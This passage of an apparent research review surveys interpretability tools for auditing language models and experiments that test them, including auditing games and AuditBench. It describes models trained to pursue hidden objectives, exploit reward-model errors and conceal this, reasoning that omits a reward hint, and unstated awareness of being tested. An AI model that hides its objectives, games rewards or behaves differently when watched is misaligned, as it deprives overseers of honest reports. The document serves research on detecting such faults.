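Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are the probe's weights, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained such probes on AI agents, which are language models that act through external tools such as databases and payment systems. Just before each step, one probe estimated whether the task needed a tool, and another estimated how risky the next action would be.

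If a probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain information that predicts the label, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But the model may not use that information. In the basketball classifier, a probe could extract an object's roundness straight from h₂, yet the classifier barely uses it. Setting h₂ to zero only lowers a basketball's score from 2.12 to 2.00, whereas setting h₁ to zero lowers it to −0.88 and changes the answer. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

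An intervention can show that a model uses a feature if the experimenters measure the right output. Tatsat and Shater set the most predictive features to zero and checked whether their probe's prediction changed. They point out that this shows what the probe relies on. To learn what the agent relies on, they would have had to let it continue from the altered activations and check whether it still called the tool.

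### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A probe requires someone to decide in advance what to look for. Examining neurons one by one doesn't solve this, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that spans many neurons and letting these directions overlap.

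Two neurons can hold three features if the features' directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. Multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of a feature's direction and adding the results gives the reading for that feature. When only the first feature is active, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Discarding the negative readings correctly leaves only the first feature. When all three features are active at once, the directions cancel, the activations are (0, 0), and nothing can recover the features. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

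A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. Its input is a list of activations *x*, and it calculates

*z* = max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

The list *z* is much longer than *x*, sometimes with a million entries, and each entry stands for one candidate feature. The second line rebuilds the activations from those entries. In the classic version, training minimises

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

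The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises large or numerous active entries, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Newer versions keep the number of active entries low in other ways.

The entries come without names. Usually a language model reads the texts that activate an entry most strongly and writes a label, such as "refrigeration". Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that such a label is a correlation: it describes the texts in which a feature appears and gives no hint of what would change if the feature were absent. To find out, they set

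do(*zᵢ* = 0)

which means forcing entry *i* to zero, removing its contribution from the model's activations, and leaving everything else alone. They did this for features whose weights pointed clearly to particular words, and measured the change in the model's raw score for the word most closely tied to each feature. As a control, they removed a different feature from the same position, matched for size. In two models, the median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the chosen features, depending on the layer, and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

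This is good evidence that those features affect those words, at least on the prompts that activate them most. It doesn't extend to every labelled feature. Only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models passed Liu and Deng's test for being tied to a group of related words. (Some of the rest may serve the network's internal bookkeeping or match no human concept.)

Other interventions have failed completely. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, an early language model. The experimenters copied five features from one prompt to another to see whether the model's preferred verb would change. With a standard sparse autoencoder, the verb never changed across 512 prompts and three repetitions. Five random features never changed it either, and two alternative sets changed it only 7% and 9% of the time. The information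 that determines the verb may be spread over more than five features or lie in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

### Activation patching and circuit tracing

Patching a language model works as it did with three numbers, except that the reviewer doesn't know which of many components to patch. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". The reviewer runs the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs the second, replaces the activation of one component *k* with the saved one, and lets the model finish. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give a typical score:

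Δ(*k*) = F(second prompt, with *k* taken from the first) − F(second prompt)

F measures the behaviour being studied, here the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". A large Δ(*k*) shows that changing this activation in this way affects the model's answer on these prompts.

Patching doesn't show that a component stores a fact or is the best place to intervene. *Behemoth* (2026), which tests methods for making models forget facts, compares patching with the results of editing. In one part of the network, patching identified the first block as most important for the subject of the fact. One editing method worked best there, but fine-tuning (training the model a little further) worked best on the last blocks.

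Patching scores also depend on choices that a summary can leave out. Lan and colleagues warn that a different second prompt can change the result, and that switching from raw scores to probabilities can change how the components rank. A patch can also produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. Researchers often exclude prompts that the model got wrong before patching, and the number excluded matters. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) kept 90 to 98% of prompt pairs in two tasks, but only 57 to 77% in a third.

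If several components together produce a behaviour, researchers call them a circuit. A circuit should contain no idle parts, so for every component *k* in circuit C,

mismatch(C without *k*) > mismatch(C)

where the mismatch is the difference between the circuit's behaviour and the whole model's. Large patching scores alone don't guarantee this.

Patching every component separately takes a long time. Circuit tracing instead uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to a particular answer, and draws the links as an attribution graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used such a graph to study why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored its tools. The model received an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning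 the conflict. In the graph, features for "ends in 91", which the model had computed before it used the tool, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. This suggests that the model answered from its own calculation. Because the links are gradient estimates, a reviewer should ask for patching tests of the few links the conclusion depends on.

### Tools that describe activations in words

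Researchers have also trained language models to read activations and describe them in English. In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained one to answer questions about a model's instructions from its activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the method to questions of any kind. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. The reviewer inserts activations from that model into a prompt and adds a question, such as "Is this statement true?" If *v* is an inserted activation and *h* is the oracle's own activation at that position, the oracle continues from

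*h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

which keeps the direction of *v* but gives it the same length as *h*. Training used about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about the model's instructions or about the words just before an activation.

In one test, the experimenters had trained models to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. The experimenters could check its answers because they knew the word, but a reviewer usually doesn't know the right answer, and the oracle can use the question itself to guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, slightly rewording a question could move the scores by about 10%, and one oracle confidently invented a reason for an answer about electronic locks. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026)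 cites tests in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) discusses how further training can leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts, so it may answer "no" even when a concept is present.

Natural-language autoencoders work without a question. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a few short paragraphs. A second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and produces an estimate *ĥ*. Training adjusts both to reduce

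average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can suggest where to look for the cause of a problem. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it, and even before anything in the prompt plausibly hinted at it. The team suspected faulty training data and then found prompts that had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language.

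They also tested some descriptions by intervening on the model's activations. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and adjusted related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the added change was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though only about half the attempts succeeded cleanly.

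Individual statements in these descriptions are often false. The Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the Opus 4.6 descriptions were 64% accurate on broad themes and 24% accurate on specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes, and trust a statement more if it recurs in the descriptions for several neighbouring words.

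Training doesn't penalise such errors much, because a description only has to distinguish one activation from others. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), true descriptions beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. They beat fluent versions with one to four statements made false only 56 to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Statements about what a model believes are harder still to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tool's descriptions mentioned a test more often when the model was being tested than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the test more realistic. They concluded that the tool can detect a model's unspoken belief that it is under test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the same pattern would appear if the activation only recorded that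 the prompt looked artificial or was laid out like a benchmark. Running the tool on real requests that happen to look like benchmark questions would help to separate these explanations.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give firmer evidence that descriptions of a model's activations can recover information the model doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a writer's native language, a blogger's age or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the prompt, it did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself.

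The same work shows that this is far from explaining behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing gave the model 30 questions with the right answer marked by a black square, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and ran the model again to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then had to identify the cause from a description alone. Changes that improved most other scores didn't improve the score on this test, perhaps because activations carry little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

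In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they edited thousands of prompts to discover what caused a model's behaviour. For example, when asked about a function called with randomNum(max, min), the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of its results in 26 of 30 answers. It did so only once when they renamed the two inputs *a* and *b*. The outputs of natural-language autoencoders almost always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour in such cases, but explicitly linked them for only 0.6% of the claims. Reading these outputs didn't help another model predict the effects of edits.

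### The model's own account

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer can read it without special tools. But this reasoning is also output, and it may leave out what decided the answer. To test whether it is faithful, a reviewer can remove a suspected cue from the prompt. If the answer changes and the original reasoning never mentioned the cue, that reasoning was at best incomplete.

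Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number when asked for a random odd number. When the system prompt hinted that even numbers earned a reward, it almost always gave an even number instead, and it never mentioned the reward. This result is fragile because it depended on small details such as the size of the reward, and the team couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model.

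Omissions also occur on ordinary prompts. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) found cases of unfaithful reasoning in prompts with no planted cue, and many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. Awareness of testing can also go unmentioned. On 10 of 16 evaluations, natural-language autoencoders flagged it in more than 5% of Opus 4.6's transcripts, and in seven of those ten evaluations the model's text never mentioned it. For comparison, the autoencoders flagged it in 4% of transcripts from real coding sessions.

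On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, however, the model mentioned being tested in its written reasoning more often than the autoencoder detected that awareness. The team had sampled only 50 positions in each long response, and the autoencoder found no sign of awareness even at positions right next to a written mention. A reviewer who relied on the autoencoder instead of reading the reasoning would have missed cases in which the model wrote that it was being tested.

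Training can make models better at predicting their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to say whether an edit would change their answers, and the models also improved on new kinds of prompt. But the researchers cite another method that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints and only 2 on more general questions, so success with hints is weak evidence of success in everyday use.

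Written reasoning is more informative when it reveals a fault than when it doesn't. If a model writes that it plans to mislead its grader, a reviewer has a strong reason to investigate, but the reviewer learns much less if the model writes nothing of the kind.

### Checks to ask for

A convincing explanation may have nothing to do with the model, so one check is to break the model and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for saliency maps in 2018 by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. Some popular methods still produced much the same maps, which therefore couldn't show what the network had learned. Lan and colleagues recommend running any tool on random models or scrambled labels and confirming that its results get worse. A reviewer could test a tool that writes descriptions by giving it activations from an unrelated text and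 checking whether the description still seems to fit.

**Reconstruction error** matters for both kinds of autoencoder, because if one explains 70% of the variance in the activations, the fault could be in the remaining 30%. But a low error doesn't make the descriptions true. For the Alignment Forum post, the experimenters trained one autoencoder normally, starting from Claude's guesses about what a small model was processing, and a second starting from guesses that Claude had made false on purpose. The normal one explained 70% of the variance and the other 68%, although 99.3% of the second one's statements were implausible. Even in the normal one, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main stage of training. Both usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough to rebuild most of the activation. The experiment used one small model and little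 data, but Bazzani and Mossing also saw some useful information become rarer with longer training while reconstruction kept improving.

A feature labelled "harmful requests" may fail to activate on a harmful request. Before treating a feature's inactivity as evidence, a reviewer needs to know its **sensitivity**, meaning how often it activates on texts where it should. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new texts similar to those that activated each feature. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People compared 62 of the missed texts with the originals and rated 79% of them indistinguishable, close to the 83% for real examples, so poorly matched texts do not explain the misses. One known cause is that a specific feature can displace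 a general one. For example, a "maths" feature may not activate on algebra because an "algebra" feature has activated instead. Larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, although they reconstruct activations better.

A complicated tool should also beat a **simple baseline**. Tatsat and Shater found that a probe on raw activations predicted tool use better than one on sparse-autoencoder features, though they kept the second probe because people can inspect its features. The activation oracles of 2025 beat every earlier interpretability tool at uncovering secrets, but on one of three tasks they did worse than the best method that needed no access to the model's internals. The strongest such method was to have the model complete a sentence like "The secret is".

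**Independent replication** can expose problems that none of these checks reveals. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study concluded that both were partly right, and that they could not be compared because their methods differed. A reviewer who read only one of the first two would have had no reason to doubt it.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of published claims, and can revise them at any time. The community would gradually turn the lessons into guidelines, and a tracking system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If an experiment failed to replicate, reviewers could see which claims had lost support. They warn against relying on such a system before people have tested it, and against treating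 a completed checklist as proof that a study is sound.

A claim that others can review must name the feature and also state its effect precisely enough that another team could test the claim and find it false. For a pneumonia network, the claim might be: "Setting this asthma feature to zero raises the predicted risk by an average of at least 5 percentage points for patients with asthma at a hospital we didn't use to find the feature. Removing a random feature of the same size changes their predicted risk by less than 1 point."

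### Models built for inspection

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues against relying on tools applied after training, because they reconstruct a model's computation from outside, introduce errors, and offer no dependable way to change what the model does. These flaws are more dangerous once a model acts on the world, because people may learn why it made a mistake only after it has caused harm.

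Yang wants models to expose several intermediate steps that people can understand without a separate tool. The rest of the computation must depend on each step, so that changing the step changes what follows. In Yang's example, a system that handles refund requests states the refund amount as a separate step, so staff can inspect and correct it before the payment goes out. Nobody needs a probe to find the amount or a patching test to learn whether the system uses it.

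The proposed design combines neural networks with symbolic systems, which use explicit concepts and rules. One existing example, NLProlog, answers questions through a series of readable proof steps and uses a neural network in each step to estimate how similar two phrases are.

Yang reports no experiments, so the evidence comes from other studies. Basu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's activations represented the relevant information almost perfectly, yet interventions based on interpretability tools couldn't reliably correct its errors. Yang also cites research showing that written reasoning doesn't always match the underlying computation. These findings support the complaint about control better than the complaint about timing. Tatsat and Shater's probes read an agent's activations before it acts, so a company could hold a risky action for approval.

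Making every part of a network readable would mean giving each concept its own direction. The network would then lose superposition and could represent far fewer concepts. Yang therefore asks for readable steps only at certain points. Even that requires a vocabulary of concepts broad enough for a general-purpose model, and nobody has one. The Cyc project began trying to write down general knowledge in symbolic form in the 1980s and has paused in recent years. Most existing systems that combine neural and symbolic methods each handle a single narrow task.

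The network would remain opaque between the readable steps. Staff could see that the system proposed a refund of £40, but not whether it would have proposed £60 to a customer with a different postcode. They would have to test that by changing the postcode or looking inside the network that chose the amount.

Other researchers are redesigning the network itself. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer built with sparse, distinct units so that people can edit its behaviour directly in the weights. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* has a similar goal and uses patching to check that editing the model's features changes its answers. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues showed that a fully readable model could match the best opaque model they tested. Until someone does the same for a general-purpose language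 model, most reviewers will have to judge models that nobody designed for inspection.

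## Experiments on whether these tools help reviewers

A tool can produce accurate information about a model without helping anyone judge the model. To test whether it helps, experimenters need models whose faults or rules they already know, and they need to compare reviewers with and without the tool. Earlier comparisons used human volunteers and simple models. Most of the recent ones use a language model as the reviewer, because it can repeat an investigation hundreds of times without remembering the answer.

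### Studies with human users

In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published one of the larger human studies, with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up either two or eight weighted facts about each one. Only some participants could see the weights, but the predictions were the same either way. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at predicting its output, so that model did well on simulatability, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely. People who saw the weights were also worse at noticing large mistakes, such as a price that was far too high for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded these participants.

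Those participants at least knew what a sensible price looked like. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues studied a harder case, where the person using an explanation doesn't know what fault to look for. They added artificial signals to training images, such as a text tag or a blurred background, and confirmed that models trained on the images relied on those signals. Then they tested heat maps, scores for human-chosen concepts, and rankings of the training images that most influenced an output. None was effective at exposing a signal the user didn't already know about, especially one as hard to see as the blur. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a signal when it didn't. The researchers who examined the COVID-19 classifiers had an easier task, because a text marker stands out on an X-ray once a heat map highlights it.

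### The 2025 auditing game

For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams to find a hidden objective in a language model. A separate group prepared the model and kept its training secret from the teams.

The objective involved reward models, which learn to imitate human judgements. Developers train a chatbot partly by rewarding it for answers that a reward model scores highly. The preparers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents describing these errors, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors that this second stage of training had left out. These behaviours had only the high scores in common, so Anthropic concluded that the model was pursuing high scores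 in general. At first the model readily said so when asked, so the preparers had to train it not to.

Three of the four teams received the model and a sample of its training data. The fourth received no data, and the teams had different levels of access to the model. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

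All three teams with access to the training data succeeded. The teams found odd behavior, such as the model including chocolate in a sushi recipe. Asked to rate its own sycophancy, the model gave itself 8.5 out of 10. Some investigators wrote the opening of a secret note for the model to continue, and it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. The decisive step was finding the few training documents that described the errors. A team could then read the list of errors in those documents or ask the model to recite it.

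The team without data failed, and Anthropic calls access to the data crucial. The score alone is weak support for this, because if exactly one of the four teams had been going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. Anthropic also advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. How the other three teams won is better evidence, but it also suggests that the finding may not apply to real models, whose faults may not come with documents that list them.

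The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder and took 90 minutes. One researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active features, and found one that was also active on the documents about reward models. The experimenters later put the same sentence into a search engine that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning, and it found the documents just as well without using the model. The team's success therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder extracted something the model was hiding.

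They then tried a case where they expected the search to fail. Searching the data for the text of an omelette recipe with chocolate in it returns other recipes. But when the model wrote that recipe, features for reward-model errors were active alongside the features for cooking. Switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. So the sparse autoencoder could connect an odd behaviour to its cause, which the search could not do. But the experimenters established this after the game, when they already knew the cause. Anthropic says the work doesn't settle whether interpretability is valuable in practice.

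A later replication gives some idea of how fragile the teams' methods were. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents. When the original model continued a third-person text about "the assistant", it revealed information about the errors in 11.4% of samples. In the new model, the rate fell close to zero after training to conceal the objective in conversations, although that training hadn't included texts of this kind. One sparse-autoencoder feature was still active whenever the model exploited an error, for example by adding pointless decimal places or recommending a film. But in the original Llama, that feature mostly responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, so a reviewer who saw it in a list might well have ignored it. The experimenters say they don't know whether it would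 have helped a team.

### AuditBench

People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and gave it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to investigate. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety, and each behaviour appeared in four versions.

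Two of the four versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and two from invented documents describing it. All four were then trained to conceal it. In each pair, one version learned only from answers that did not admit the behaviour. The other was also shown answers that did admit it, as examples of what to avoid, and this made it better at concealment.

The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it submitted up to ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times with each combination of model and tool, for a total of 896 investigations per tool.

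With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% using only the model's outputs. An assistant model writes 20 or 100 varied openings, the model under investigation continues each as plain text without the usual chat format, and the tool returns all the results at once. Two similar tools, one that had the model write the user's messages and one that wrote the first words of the model's answers, reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of the three methods was better than chat when the agent had to write the openings itself, one at a time. Part of their advantage may therefore come from the number of answers the agent sees, since text returned by a tool didn't count towards the agent's limit.

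The five internal tools helped much less, and only with some of the models:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Concealment training | Average effect of adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Within 1 point of zero |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Activation oracles were among the best of the five tools. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on average. The logit lens converts activations from partway through a network into the words the network would produce if it stopped there. The worst tool, which pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%. Under its influence, the models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent wasted time investigating.

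Some tools had large effects on individual behaviours that don't show in the averages. One behaviour was scepticism about laws on AI. In the document-trained version with weaker concealment, the agent found it in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder's features about government and regulation prompted the agent to ask the right questions. But the agent succeeded in 15 attempts with each of two output-only tools. Another behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, and none of the internal tools helped the agent find it. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the version.

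A reviewer should be careful in applying these success rates, because the agent was told that every model had a planted behaviour and could make ten guesses. Nobody measured how often it would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none. Suppose, generously, that it never would, and that a reviewer starts with a 10% probability of a fault. If an investigation that finds 58% of faults finds nothing, the probability falls to 4.5%. Average success was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. At that rate, the probability would fall only to 8%.

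### Pando

The search engine in the 2025 game showed that an internal tool can seem useful because nobody has tried an easier way to get the same information. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to control for this. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes or no according to known rules. Every input had ten fields, and each rule used one to four of them. For example, whether a request violates a policy might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk.

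A third of the models learned to give the true reasons after their answers. Another third learned to give false reasons, which named only fields that the rule did not use. The rest learned to answer without giving reasons.

GPT-5.1 then received ten random inputs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, the output of one tool. It wrote down its best guess at the rule. A second language model used this guess to predict the model's answers to the other 90 inputs in the test, and the score was the share it predicted correctly.

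Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an internal tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Acc\* is the highest accuracy that anyone could achieve in predicting Y from X and the evidence in brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the examples, the reasons and the new input. If it is zero, the tool can't improve an ideal prediction.

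An example shows how the proof works. Suppose the evidence gives a 60% chance of "yes". An ideal predictor predicts "yes" and is right 60% of the time. The tool's output then raises the chance to 90% half the time and lowers it to 30% the other half. The predictor is now right 90% of the time in the first case and, by predicting "no", 70% in the second. The average is 80%, a gain of 20 percentage points. The gain can never exceed the average shift in probability, which is 30 points here. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that shift by the mutual information, which here is about 0.205 on a scale where a fair coin toss contains 0.693. The limit is therefore √(0.205/2), or about 32 points.

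The limit is loose when a tool provides any information. It allows a gain of 5 points from a tool that provides only 0.005 units of information, less than 1% of the information in a coin toss. The limit also applies only to ideal predictors. A real predictor can overlook what a tool provides, or gain from a tool that only presents familiar information more clearly. The result is useful mainly because it shows that an experiment must hold the examples and the model's own reasons fixed.

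These are the average accuracies, with margins of error of about 2 points either way:

| What the predictor saw | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the model's reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Examples and plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
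| Examples and sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When a model gave true reasons, reading them was better than using any internal tool. When it gave false reasons or none, gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points. Relevance patching, which uses a modified gradient calculation, was the best of these methods. The other internal tools made little or no difference.

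Gradients helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting the model's answers. Zhong and colleagues scored each guessed rule from 0 to 100, subtracting points for fields it wrongly included or left out. For models that gave no reasons, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4. Predicting answers also requires exact thresholds, such as a risk above 70, which the gradients didn't supply. The field score matters more than prediction accuracy to a reviewer who wants to know whether a lending model uses an applicant's postcode.

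The gain in accuracy looks smaller when the baseline is a simple program with no access to the model's internals. The program generated many possible rules of the right general form, kept those that fitted the ten examples, and took a vote among them. Its accuracy was 77.1% for models without reasons and 78.5% for models with false reasons, close to that of the best internal tool. Knowing the general form of the rule helped nearly as much as having the gradients, but a reviewer of a real model rarely knows that form.

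Zhong and colleagues also asked an AI agent to improve on these methods. In about 25 hours it tried 78 variants, including new ways of using sparse autoencoders and attention, and gained only one or two points. They argue that tools that do poorly on such a simple task are unlikely to work in a real investigation. That is plausible, but the experiment was harder than real reviewing in one respect, because the predictor couldn't choose its own inputs. A reviewer who could query a model freely would change one field at a time and see how the answer changed. In the experiment, the advantage of internal tools shrank as the number of examples grew.

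### Behaviour that nobody planted

Tools are easy to score on planted rules and faults, but reviewers ultimately care about faults that arise on their own. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools on naturally arising behaviour with a system called CHIVE, which finds oddities in a model's ordinary answers and runs experiments to determine their causes. It samples 30 answers to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A stronger model picks out unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour recurs after each edit.

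One of the behaviours was Gemma 3's mistake about the function randomNum(max, min). The code multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9, apparently because the names "max" and "min" suggested a range. The mistake almost disappeared when the experimenters renamed the two inputs.

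The experimenters turned such results into claims like "Renaming these inputs would change how often the mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points." They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. The false claims were also plausible, because the investigating model had thought those edits worth trying. A predictor then read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either unaided or with up to five uses of a tool. The scores are AUROC, for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3:

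| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools didn't help with a second target model either. Letting Opus use each tool more times made no difference, and neither did having another model spend a night trying to improve the instructions.

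The tools did change the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did matter and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so these effects roughly cancelled out.

In one case, a user asked about streamers on the video site Twitch without naming any, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared only in that setting.

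People who use these tools often defend them as a source of ideas rather than proof. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four published cases in which natural-language autoencoders had suggested why a model misbehaved or how it worked. One was the model that answered English prompts in Russian because of badly translated training data. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older language models and asked for five hypotheses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. An ordinary language model could therefore have suggested the same ideas, though the tool may still have saved the original researchers some effort.

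### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Planted faults may be unusually easy for internal tools to find. In 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues showed that training a model on a narrow topic leaves traces in its activations that often show what the topic was. In several auditing games, investigators succeeded by looking for an active concept that the prompt didn't mention. This wouldn't have worked for the randomNum mistake, because the names that caused it were in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues think this is a large part of why tools that had helped in auditing games didn't help with natural behaviour.

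The AuditBench results also depended heavily on how the experimenters had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training to conceal it, and 22.2% on the hardest group. The best tool, which has the model continue plain text, did especially well on models trained on documents, which are also plain text. Nobody knows which of these models, if any, a future model with a real hidden objective would resemble.

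Planting can also make faults harder to find than they would naturally be. Developers don't normally train a model to deny its faults, and a fault caused by carelessness may be easy to see. Sheshadri and colleagues found one in their own models. In about 11% of the training pairs for the stronger concealment training, a user's message had been put where the model's answer should have been. The models trained on this data sometimes finished an answer and then made up the user's reply. The researchers discovered this by scanning 11,060 transcripts with an automatic grader, and traced it to the training data. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the corrected results, chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of investigations, close to the figure of about 37% first announced in March 2026.

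That fault appeared in two-thirds of test answers from the worst-affected model, so anyone reading its output would have noticed it. The natural behaviours in the CHIVE experiment were also common, because the system only investigated those that occurred in at least 30% of answers. None of these experiments shows how well any tool finds natural faults that are both rare and concealed, which are the faults a reviewer has most reason to fear.

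### Whether the tools or their users fell short

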